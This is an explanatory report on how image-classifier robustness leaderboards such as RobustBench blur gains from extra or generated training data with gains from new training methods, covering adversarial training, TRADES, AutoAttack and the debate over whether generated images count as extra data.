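# Separating extra-data gains from method gains on robustness leaderboards

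## Robust accuracy, extra training data and the problem of comparing entries

A robustness leaderboard ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image within a fixed limit. This report mostly concerns RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020) to show which ideas in robust training work. A classifier can rank high because its makers found a better training method, but also because they trained on more images, used a bigger network or trained for longer. Its score combines all of these effects in a single number.

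Mixing the two kinds of gain matters because extra data can add far more robust accuracy than a change of method. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) reached 57.14% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark using only its own training images, and 65.87% with nearly the same recipe plus outside images. In the same study, on a smaller network without outside images, a different loss function (TRADES, explained below) added 1.1 percentage points, averaging the network's weights over the course of training added 1.4, and a different activation function added 0.8. Comparing a new method trained with extra images to an old one trained without them therefore mainly measures the effect of the images. RobustBench highlights the entries that used extra data but does not estimate how many points the data contributed.

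### Adversarial examples and the CIFAR datasets

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an image $x$ that a classifier labels correctly and searches for a small, often imperceptible change $\delta$ such that the classifier mislabels $x+\delta$. A convention called the threat model sets how large the change may be. For CIFAR-10 it is usually an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which means that the attacker may move each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, up or down by at most 8. That is only about 3% of the range, but a 32×32 color image has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in its most damaging direction. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that an ordinary network with 96% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images has 0% accuracy under this attack.

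CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. One percentage point of robust accuracy is 100 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same split over 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, both are labeled subsets of a far larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images (80M-TI). That collection was therefore an obvious source of more CIFAR-like images.

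### Adversarial training and TRADES

The standard defense is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the attack limit. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the limit, moves every color value a small step in the direction that raises the loss,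 pulls the result back inside the limit if it has strayed, and repeats. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 for each training image. The network then trains on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one. Adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which is one reason computing power also affects the rankings.

TRADES is the best-known variant. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting robust error into two parts: the images that a classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and the images that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their loss has a term for each:

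$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The term with $L$ is the ordinary loss on clean images. The term with $D$ penalizes any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the clean loss. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.7% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. The penalty term does not contain the label $y$, which suggests that unlabeled images might improve robustness nearly as much as labeled ones.

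TRADES is also an early example of how hard it is to judge a method's contribution from published scores. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% for it, more than nine points above the 47.04% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same network with each loss, kept the rest of the set-up fixed and used stronger attacks, they got 51.91% for TRADES and 50.80% for the older method. Much of the original margin probably came from when training stopped. Adversarially trained networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it keeps rising on training images. Stopping early had already been found to improve the older method about as much as TRADES did.

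### AutoAttack as an upper bound

Robust accuracy has an exact definition, but computing it exactly is intractable. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The images that the attack breaks are not robust, but some of the others may also be vulnerable to changes that the attack missed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack inflates it.

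Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to make the bound tighter and the same for everyone. It consists of four attacks, run in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack with a loss based on ratios of differences between the network's output scores;
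- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and only queries the network.

Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero. Plain PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. The loss based on ratios avoids this problem because ratios of differences between scores do not change under such scaling. AutoAttack has nothing to tune, so a defense's makers cannot, deliberately or otherwise, pick settings that suit their defense.

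Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. One network that Gowal and colleagues trained with outside images and a different loss, MART, scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under their stronger attacks. That 10.45-point difference is larger than the 8.7 points between their headline results with and without outside images, so results from different papers are comparable only if the attack is the same. Many of the early results on extra data predate AutoAttack, and their scores do not belong in the same column as later ones.

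### Why robust training needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a toy problem to make the theoretical case for extra data. An "image" is a list of $d$ numbers. Images of one class scatter around a center $\theta^*$ and images of the other around $-\theta^*$. Each coordinate of the center is about 1 in size, and the noise on each coordinate is much larger, about $d^{1/4}$.

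One labeled example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier with 1% error here. The classifier is linear, and its weights are the example multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Each weight is mostly noise, but across all $d$ coordinates the small signals add up to a score of about $d$. An attacker can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. With weights this noisy, that is about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$, which far exceeds the signal when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$ and reduces the attacker's effect accordingly, so the classifier withstands the attack once $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm needs at least this many examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and that with fewer it does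 barely better than a coin flip under attack.

If CIFAR-10 were like this, better methods could raise robust accuracy on its 50,000 training images only up to a limit, and going further would take more data. But CIFAR-10 may not be like this. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a second toy problem, with coordinates that are always +1 or −1, in which rounding each input to the nearer of the two values removes the need for extra data. How much extra data robustness requires therefore depends on the distribution, a point that the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also draws from this literature. On CIFAR-10 itself, Schmidt and colleagues found overfitting. An adversarially trained network fitted the training set completely, even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones. A shortage of data could produce this result. However,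 Gowal and colleagues later reached 57.14% on the same 50,000 images, so changes in method and model size could still add at least ten points without more data.

### Where extra images come from

The simplest extra data are external images with human labels. The house-number dataset SVHN has a core training set of 73,000 images and another 531,000 labeled images, so it allows a clean test of how much extra data helps. Using a smaller attack limit of 4/255, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured 75.3% robust accuracy with the core set and 86.4% with both sets. When they replaced the additional images' labels with an ordinary classifier's guesses, they still got 86.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images rather than their human labels.

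These guessed labels, called pseudo-labels, made 80M-TI usable for CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier is far from robust but quite accurate on clean images, so most of its guesses are right. Carmon and colleagues trained a network to tell the ten CIFAR-10 classes from everything else, took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class from 80M-TI, and left out any that were close to a test image. They then used TRADES to train on the resulting 500,000 pseudo-labeled images together with the original 50,000. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), Uesato and colleagues independently found that, on standard datasets, unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labeled images gave.

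Pre-training brings in outside images less visibly. Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10 in only five passes over the data. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100. The final training stage uses only CIFAR images, but the network has already been trained on more than a million others. The gain did not depend on ImageNet pictures of the same things, since removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 reduced it by only about one point in a check on a smaller network.

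Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained a generative model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and sampled new images from it. They pseudo-labeled these with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images, then mixed them with the original images for adversarial training. The method uses no outside images, and researchers disagree about whether the generated images count as extra data.

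Part of the motive for generating images was that MIT had withdrawn 80M-TI in the summer of 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures in it. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020) carried MIT's statement, which asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. Many strong leaderboard entries had been trained on part of it. Researchers who comply with the request cannot retrain those entries or train a new method on the same data, so they cannot make the comparison that would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

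### Data gain, method gain and interaction

That comparison needs four training runs. Take an old method and a new one, train each with and without the extra images, keep the network and the training budget fixed, and write $R$ for the robust accuracy of each run:

| | Benchmark's training set only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | $R_{00}$ | $R_{01}$ |
| New method | $R_{10}$ | $R_{11}$ |

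The data gain is the difference along a row: $R_{01}-R_{00}$ for the old method, $R_{11}-R_{10}$ for the new one. The method gain is the difference down a column: $R_{10}-R_{00}$ without extra images, $R_{11}-R_{01}$ with them. The interaction is the amount by which the method gain changes when the extra images come in:

$$I = (R_{11}-R_{01}) - (R_{10}-R_{00})$$

Suppose a new loss raises robust accuracy from 50% to 51% without extra images, and from 58% to 58.2% with them. The method gain falls from 1 point to 0.2, so the interaction is −0.8 points. Negative interactions are probably fairly common, because a method that works by reducing overfitting has less overfitting to reduce when there are more images. But the interaction could also be positive, since some methods may need a lot of data before they help.

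A leaderboard seldom has all four cells. Often it has the old method without extra images and the new method with them, and the difference between these is

$$R_{11}-R_{00} = (R_{10}-R_{00}) + (R_{01}-R_{00}) + I$$

which is the method gain without extra images, plus the old method's data gain, plus the interaction. Two numbers cannot determine three unknowns. The opposite pairing is just as misleading: a better method trained on 50,000 images can rank well below a worse one that had 550,000.

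Real entries also rarely keep everything else fixed. Model size is the most obvious difference. WRN-28-10, a WideResNet with 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10, has 36 million parameters, and WRN-70-16 has 267 million. With outside images, the final recipe of Gowal and colleagues scored 62.76% on the smaller network and 65.87% on the larger one. Entries also differ in activation functions and weight averaging, and each can raise robust accuracy as much as a new loss function. In their baseline without outside images, replacing a stepwise learning-rate schedule with a smooth cosine one lowered robust accuracy by more than three points. Ten runs of that baseline gave 50.80% with a spread of ±0.23, so a gain of a few tenths of a point reported from a single run may be due to chance.

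Training length complicates comparisons made at "the same training budget", because the gain from extra data depends on it. Gowal and colleagues trained the small network for different numbers of epochs, each counted as 50,000 images. At 100 epochs it reached 49.89% without the 80M-TI images and 53.20% with them, a data gain of 3.3 points. At 400 epochs it reached 50.16% and 58.41%, a gain of 8.3 points. By then the network without extra images was getting slightly worse, having peaked at around 200 epochs, while the network with them was still improving. A short training run can therefore understate the value of the extra images by more than half, so a data gain is hard to interpret without the training length.

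## How RobustBench and other leaderboards mark extra data

RobustBench's only systematic information about training data is a yes/no column headed "Extra data". A tick usually means that the classifier's makers used real images from outside the benchmark for adversarial training or pre-training. Generated images do not normally count. A classifier trained with 300 million of them gets a cross, just like one trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. RobustBench puts all of these classifiers in one ranking.

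### Entry rules and the origin of the mark

Croce and colleagues admit a classifier to RobustBench only if it meets three conditions. Its gradients with respect to the input must generally be nonzero, and it must classify images without randomness and without running an optimization loop. Defenses that break these conditions often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust. Submitters must also have a publicly available paper and share the trained weights, at least privately. Those who run AutoAttack themselves can get a temporary entry without sharing the weights, but RobustBench labels it "unverified" and may remove it later.

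RobustBench's rules do not limit the number of training images, the size of the network or the computing power. Croce and colleagues wanted to measure robustness reliably, and they left developers free to train as they like. They highlight extra data because it "gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". At the time, the extra data were often the 500,000 pseudo-labeled images that Carmon and colleagues had taken from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset (80M-TI).

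A score is much easier to check than a network's training data. The maintainers themselves run AutoAttack on the submitted weights, which takes about 12 hours on one GPU for a WRN-28-10. But the weights come without a list of training images, and repeating the training would take far more GPU time. The extra-data mark therefore depends on what the submitter declares. According to the package description by Croce and colleagues, the evaluation software creates a file for each new model and fills in only the accuracies. The submitter adds the rest by hand, including a true-or-false field called "additional_data". The instructions include an example file but do not define additional data.

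### Reading a row

Besides the extra-data mark, each row on RobustBench lists the paper's title and venue, the architecture, the clean accuracy and two figures for robust accuracy. The first is the AutoAttack result. The second, which determines the rank, is the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that AutoAttack or any other attack has produced. Another column shows warnings that AutoAttack may be unreliable for the model. One sign of this is that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, which suggests that the gradients were misleading.

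The 16th entry on CIFAR-10 is a WRN-70-16 with an added neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its AutoAttack result is 71.28%, the fifth highest in the table, but the row has a reliability warning. Attack images prepared on the network it was built from lowered the figure to 64.20%. The row also has a tick for extra data, and a note under the title identifies the underlying network, which Rebuffi and colleagues trained with outside images for *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

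RobustBench corrects the ranking when AutoAttack turns out to be too weak, but not when a classifier was trained on extra data. The ODE network, which used extra images, ranks 16th only because of a stronger attack. Without that attack it would rank fourth, since one of the four entries with a higher AutoAttack result also dropped below 71.28% under another attack.

Other notes identify ensembles, compressed networks, methods designed for fast training, and papers that used an attack limit of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. Croce and colleagues added these notes because such factors strongly affect the results. Readers can also search the table by title, venue or architecture, which helps them find entries that share a network.

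### Generated images get a cross

The notes are also where RobustBench reports generated images, for example with the sentence "It uses additional 50M synthetic images in training". The top entry on the CIFAR-100 table of RobustBench has this note. It comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) by Wang and colleagues. Here it is next to four others:

| Rank | Entry | Network | Images beyond CIFAR-100 | Best known robust accuracy | "Extra data" |
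|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wang and colleagues (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 42.66% | no |
| 7 | Gowal and colleagues (2020) | WRN-70-16 | real images from 80M-TI | 36.88% | yes |
| 10 | Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 34.64% | no |
| 27 | Gowal and colleagues (2020) | WRN-70-16 | none | 30.03% | no |
| 32 | Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) | WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, for pre-training | 28.42% | yes |

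Wang and colleagues used a thousand generated images for every real one in the CIFAR-100 training set. Their entry has a cross, as does the 27th entry, which was trained without additional images. A reader who took the cross to mean "trained on CIFAR-100 alone" would badly overestimate what a training method can do with 50,000 images.

The same convention covers a much larger part of the CIFAR-10 table. Of its 98 defended classifiers, 26 have a tick and 72 have a cross. According to their notes, 22 of those 72 used generated images, in amounts from 1 million to 300 million. The first 19 entries with a cross all used generated images, and the best one without such a note is in 38th place, at 58.09%. A reader has to go through the notes one at a time to find out how far methods have come on the original training set alone. The CIFAR-100 table is similar but smaller, with 9 ticks and 29 crosses,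 10 of which have notes reporting generated images.

This convention goes back at least to 2021. In the paper by Croce and colleagues, the third-placed CIFAR-10 entry had a cross and a note about 1 million synthetic images. Six of the top ten entries then had a tick, and the other four used generated images. The leader, a network that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained with outside images, scored 66.56%. It is now 11th, and all ten entries above it depend on generated images, either directly or through a network they build on. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues describe the increasing dominance of models trained on huge synthetic datasets as a reason to question the reported gains. As a result of this change, the mark separates the top entries much less well than it did in 2021. Six of today's top ten have a cross, but none of those six used CIFAR-10 images alone.

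### Marks that do not fit the convention

Some marks are hard to reconcile with this practice. MeanSparse modifies a network that has already been adversarially trained. RobustBench lists two MeanSparse entries on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, and all three have a tick, although the networks they modify have crosses. The CIFAR-100 entry, in second place, modifies the first-place network by Wang and colleagues, so both rely on the same 50 million generated images.

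The notes on the MeanSparse entries mention no outside images. Whoever filled in the field probably counted the generated images used to train the original network as additional data. That is a reasonable reading of the term, but generated images aren't counted in the other entries. Alternatively, the makers may have used outside images and left them out of the notes. Sorting entries into two groups by this column puts a network in one group and a lightly modified copy of it in the other.

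Two ensemble methods, MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing, look inconsistent in the same way but may not be. Both have ticks on CIFAR-10, where their notes mention 50 million synthetic images for the robust network in the ensemble. The ticks are not a recent mistake, since they also appear in the older copy of the table in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, a test question for language models. However, each ensemble also contains an ordinary ResNet-152, and the ticks may be there because that network was trained on outside images. A second Adaptive Smoothing entry, on CIFAR-100, supports this explanation, since it has a tick and a ResNet-152 but no note about synthetic images. The notes do not give the ResNet-152's training data, so a reader would have to look it up in the papers.

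The neural ODE network is a simpler case. It was built from a network with a tick, and it has a tick too. If RobustBench gave every derived model the same mark as its starting network, the MeanSparse entries would have crosses. The discrepancy affects only a few rows, but two are in the CIFAR-10 top ten and one is second on CIFAR-100, where readers are most likely to look.

### What a yes/no mark leaves out

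Even if the marks were consistent, a single yes or no would cover very different situations. For example, the entry by Carmon and colleagues, which used 500,000 CIFAR-like images, has the same tick as the network that Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet. The mark also doesn't show how many outside images an entry used, and none of the 26 ticked entries on CIFAR-10 has a note that gives their number or source. RobustBench therefore has more detail about the generated images, which it does not count as extra data, than about the real images, which it does.

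The notes usually give the number of generated images, but not which generator produced them or what data it was trained on. A generator trained on outside images could bring in outside information indirectly, and neither the "additional_data" field nor the standard wording of the notes has a place to record this.

Training length and computing power are also missing. The example file in the package description has fields for the paper, dataset, architecture, attack limit and accuracies, but none for epochs, batch size or GPU hours. Its field for the number of forward passes relates to the computation needed to run the classifier, not to train it. Because the gain from extra data depends on training length, the same images can help one entry much more than another, even when both have identical marks.

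Some papers include more of this information in their own tables. *AROID* (2023), which presents a method for choosing the augmentations applied to each training image, also has an "Extra Data" column, but with entries such as "10M Synthetic", and it has columns for the number of epochs and the batch size. One row is for PORT, a 2021 method that reached 60.27% with 10 million generated images, 200 epochs and a batch size of 128. The score comes from RobustBench, where the same model has a cross under "Extra data". The two tables therefore have opposite entries for the same result under the same heading, and *AROID*'s more detailed entry is more useful.

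The model tables in the package description by Croce and colleagues omit both the extra-data column and the notes. They list only an identifier, the paper, the two accuracies, the architecture and the venue. The CIFAR-100 table, for instance, has two rows for the same 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues and the same WRN-70-16 network, one at 36.88% and one at 30.03%. Only the identifiers, "Gowal2020Uncovering_extra" and "Gowal2020Uncovering", hint at the reason for the difference.

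These identifiers are not systematic enough to replace the missing column. Some contain "extra" for outside images or "ddpm" for images from a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. The identifiers for the entry by Carmon and colleagues and the entries by Wang and colleagues contain neither. A more misleading case appears on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a different threat model, in which the attacker may change an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. It includes two WRN-34-10 networks from one 2020 paper, and only one has "extra" in its identifier, although the 2021 leaderboard marks both as using extra data.

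Makers of robust ImageNet classifiers often start from a network that someone else has pre-trained. That pre-training may have used only ImageNet or a much larger collection. The tick for Hendrycks and colleagues on the CIFAR tables suggests that pre-training on outside images should count as extra data. The package's ImageNet table has neither marks nor notes, so it is unclear whether RobustBench follows this precedent there. The leading network in that table is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 59.68% robust accuracy at a limit of 4/255, and its row doesn't show how its makers initialized it. Croce and colleagues do explicitly let makers choose the image resolution and preprocessing, which they treat as design choices comparable to the choice of architecture.

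### Separate lists and flags elsewhere

RobustBench, which grew out of an AutoAttack leaderboard that Croce and colleagues no longer maintain, has a single ranking. A simple alternative is to rank entries with and without external data separately, as Gowal and colleagues did for the leading CIFAR-10 entries in their 2021 paper on generated data. The best entry without external data had 57.14% robust accuracy, and the fifth-best with external data had 59.64%, so a combined top five would have included no method that used only the benchmark's images. Their term "external data" is clearer than "extra data" about which images it covers, because images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 are extra but arguably not external. Entries within a list are still not comparable, because the networks in the list without external data range from WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16.

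Papers with Code, a site that collected results from machine-learning papers, let readers separate ordinary image-classification entries that used extra training data from those that did not. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used both sets to estimate how much clean accuracy robust classifiers lose compared with ordinary ones. According to Bunzel, the set without extra data excludes models pre-trained on very large outside collections, such as the 300 million images of Google's JFT-300M or billions of images from Instagram. Papers with Code therefore counted pre-training as extra data, at least in principle.

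The figures suggest that the flag, which depends on volunteers or submitters, did not work well among the highest scores, where it matters most. The best ImageNet score is 91.0% in both sets, and the median of the top ten is 89.85% in both. Bunzel identifies the 91.0% model as CoCa, which Google pre-trained on billions of images outside ImageNet. If the set without extra data contains CoCa, someone must have entered the flag wrongly or left it blank. On CIFAR-10, the best score is also the same in both sets, and the top-ten medians differ by less than 0.2 points.

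Bunzel considers the references without extra data a fairer comparison for robust models trained only on the standard training set, and compares the ten most robust models on each leaderboard with them. But none of the ten on CIFAR-10 was trained only on the standard training set. Nine used generated images, and the tenth, the neural ODE network, used outside images.

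## Whether images from a generator count as extra data

Nearly all of the strongest CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on generated images, so how to interpret the upper half of the table depends on whether these images count as extra data. The dispute is partly about whether a generator that has seen only the 50,000 training images can add any information to them. It is also about fair comparison, since generated images can raise robust accuracy by several points whether or not they contain anything new.

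### Training on generated images

In the 2021 procedure of Gowal and colleagues, the generator and the ordinary classifier that usually labels its images both learn from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone. Gowal and colleagues collect 100,000 generated images per class, a million in all, and train the robust classifier on a mix of these and the real images:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta, x+\delta, f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

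Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ is the real training set, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution that the generator samples from, and $f_{\text{NR}}(x)$ is the label that the ordinary (non-robust) classifier gives $x$. The mixing factor $\alpha$ is the share of real images in each training batch. At $\alpha=1$ the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training, and at $\alpha=0$ the robust classifier is trained only on generated images. Gowal and colleagues replace this loss with TRADES in their CIFAR-10 experiments but keep the mix of real and generated images.

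Without the mixing factor, real images would make up less than 5% of each batch. With $\alpha=0.8$, each real image appears about 320 times in a 400-epoch run (20 million images, counting repeats), and each generated image appears about four times.

Ten runs of a WRN-28-10 without generated images averaged 54.44%, with a spread of ±0.39. Adding images from a diffusion model, in the best proportion, raised this to 60.73%. Training on a million of these images and no real ones gave 58.43%, about four points more than training on the real images alone.

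Added images can improve robustness even if they don't look real. Gowal and colleagues also tried a very simple generator. For each class, they compressed the 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates with principal component analysis and fitted a multivariate Gaussian to those coordinates. They then drew new points from the Gaussian and converted them back into pixels, which produced extremely blurry images. With 80% real images and 20% generated images in each batch, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points to 55.37%.

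That gain isn't large compared with the spread between runs, and it is slightly overstated because 80% was the best of several proportions tested. But every proportion between 50% and 90% helped, so the effect is probably real. It is also about as large as the gain from TRADES or from weight averaging in the group's 2020 study. A mean and a covariance for each class contain only information already in the training set, so here at least the classifier must be making better use of the same information.

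### When generated images are good enough

Gowal and colleagues prove two results about when training on generated images works as well as training on the true distribution of images. Both assume that the ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly. For a network of limited size, generated images work as well if the generator produces each realistic image with exactly its true probability, because the two training problems are then identical.

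For a network of unlimited size, the generator can be much worse. It needs some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of the space of realistic images. It must also never produce an image that is within the attack limit of a realistic one but gets a different label from the ordinary classifier. Without such conflicts, the network can reduce its error on generated images to zero, and if those images cover all the realistic ones, its error on real images is also zero.

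This would explain why blurs can help. If it is right, larger networks should also get more out of imperfect images. To test this, Gowal and colleagues treated images from one generator, BigGAN, as the real data. They trained on 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes, then tested on unseen BigGAN images. A WRN-70-16 beat a much smaller ResNet-18 by 17.37 points.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and no real generator or classifier meets them exactly. The ordinary classifier in the main experiments had 95.68% test accuracy. With a classifier that had only 74.47% test accuracy, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy.

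The more important limitation for the dispute over extra data is that the generator and the ordinary classifier both have to learn from the same 50,000 images. The proofs assume that both have learned well enough, but do not show that 50,000 images are enough for this. Schmidt and colleagues proved that their toy problem requires a minimum number of examples, and this minimum also applies to an algorithm that trains a generator along the way. Only real examples count toward it, however many the generator produces.

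### Generated images as augmentation

The simplest argument against calling generated images extra data is that the procedure uses no outside images. Gowal and colleagues limit their CIFAR-10 experiments to generators trained solely on the original training set, and they compare their results with entries that use no external data. In an earlier 2021 study, Rebuffi and colleagues classed generated images as "data-driven augmentations". In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) say their results use "no external datasets" and call generated data "a type of learning-based data augmentation". On this view, a generator does the same job as a random crop or a horizontal flip, which also makes new training images from existing ones, and no leaderboard marks flips as extra data.

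The comparison is awkward in one respect, because Rebuffi and colleagues took a training recipe designed for external images and used generated ones instead. The generated images therefore served as new data in training, whatever they were called.

Generated images also resemble new data more than augmented data. Gowal and colleagues pooled 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and found each generated image's nearest neighbor in the pool. They measured distance in the feature space of Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. New images from the true distribution should have neighbors in all three groups equally often. For the diffusion model, 29% of the neighbors were training images and 29% were test images. For mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images, 90% were training images and 4% were test images. For other augmentations,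 such as CutMix and RandAugment, at least 60% were training images.

Supporters of the augmentation view can use this result to argue that a generator is simply a better augmentation, while their opponents can argue that something that behaves like new data should count as new data. Pan and colleagues even ask whether similarity to the test images is an "implicit information advantage".

### What the data-processing inequality rules out

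A theorem from information theory seems to settle the matter in favor of the augmentation view. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set it out for language models, but the mathematics is general. Let $X$ be the underlying source that a model should learn about (here, the true distribution of labeled images), $D$ the training set and $Z$ the trained classifier. If the training procedure has no information about $X$ beyond what is in $D$, then

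$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. Training a generator, sampling from it and labeling the samples are all steps on the way from $D$ to $Z$, so the limit is the same with 300 million generated images as with none. The randomness in the sampling does not help either, because random noise carries no information about $X$.

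Generated images could still help without violating the inequality. Robust accuracy depends on how much of the information in $D$ a training procedure turns into correct decisions under attack, which mutual information doesn't measure. For example, a file with copies of all 50,000 training images reaches the limit exactly but cannot classify anything. Better methods and larger networks had already raised robust accuracy without new images, and a generator could be another way to use a fixed training set better.

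In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the apparent paradox to classical information theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. In principle, everything it learned follows from the rules, but no real learner could have derived it from them without a great deal of computation. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which is the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they argue that computation can increase it.

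Something similar may happen with CIFAR-10. Learning to produce whole images may reveal structure that a classifier trained on one label per image would otherwise miss. This is speculative, since Finzi and colleagues' argument is not about adversarial training, and they don't estimate how many points a generator should add.

Li and colleagues also extend the inequality to cover an outside signal $S$, such as a second model or an automatic checker:

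$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D)$$

The last term is the information about $X$ that the signal provides beyond the training set. It gives a precise test for extra data in the informational sense, because the limit rises only if something in the procedure carries information about the images or classes that the training set lacks.

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that synthetic data improve a model only when such a signal is present. That is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 results, where even blurry images sampled from a fitted Gaussian helped. The conflict probably arises because Li and colleagues mostly consider a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Gowal and colleagues generate images once, use them to train a different network and usually include real images in the training data.

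### Reasons to treat generated images separately

A generator has a large effect on the score even if it adds no outside information. Gowal and colleagues used the same robust training procedure with images from five generators, all fitted to the same 50,000 images, and tuned the mix of real and generated images for each. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones. Lower is better.

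| Generator | FID of the images used | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Robust accuracy differs by more than five points between the VDVAE and the diffusion model, even though the adversarial training method is the same. Each generator's architecture and training objective embody its designers' assumptions about images, and the robust classifier benefits from those assumptions when it trains on the samples. If a paper tests a new loss with images from a new generator and compares it to an old loss with images from an older one, some of the apparent method gain may come from progress in image generation.

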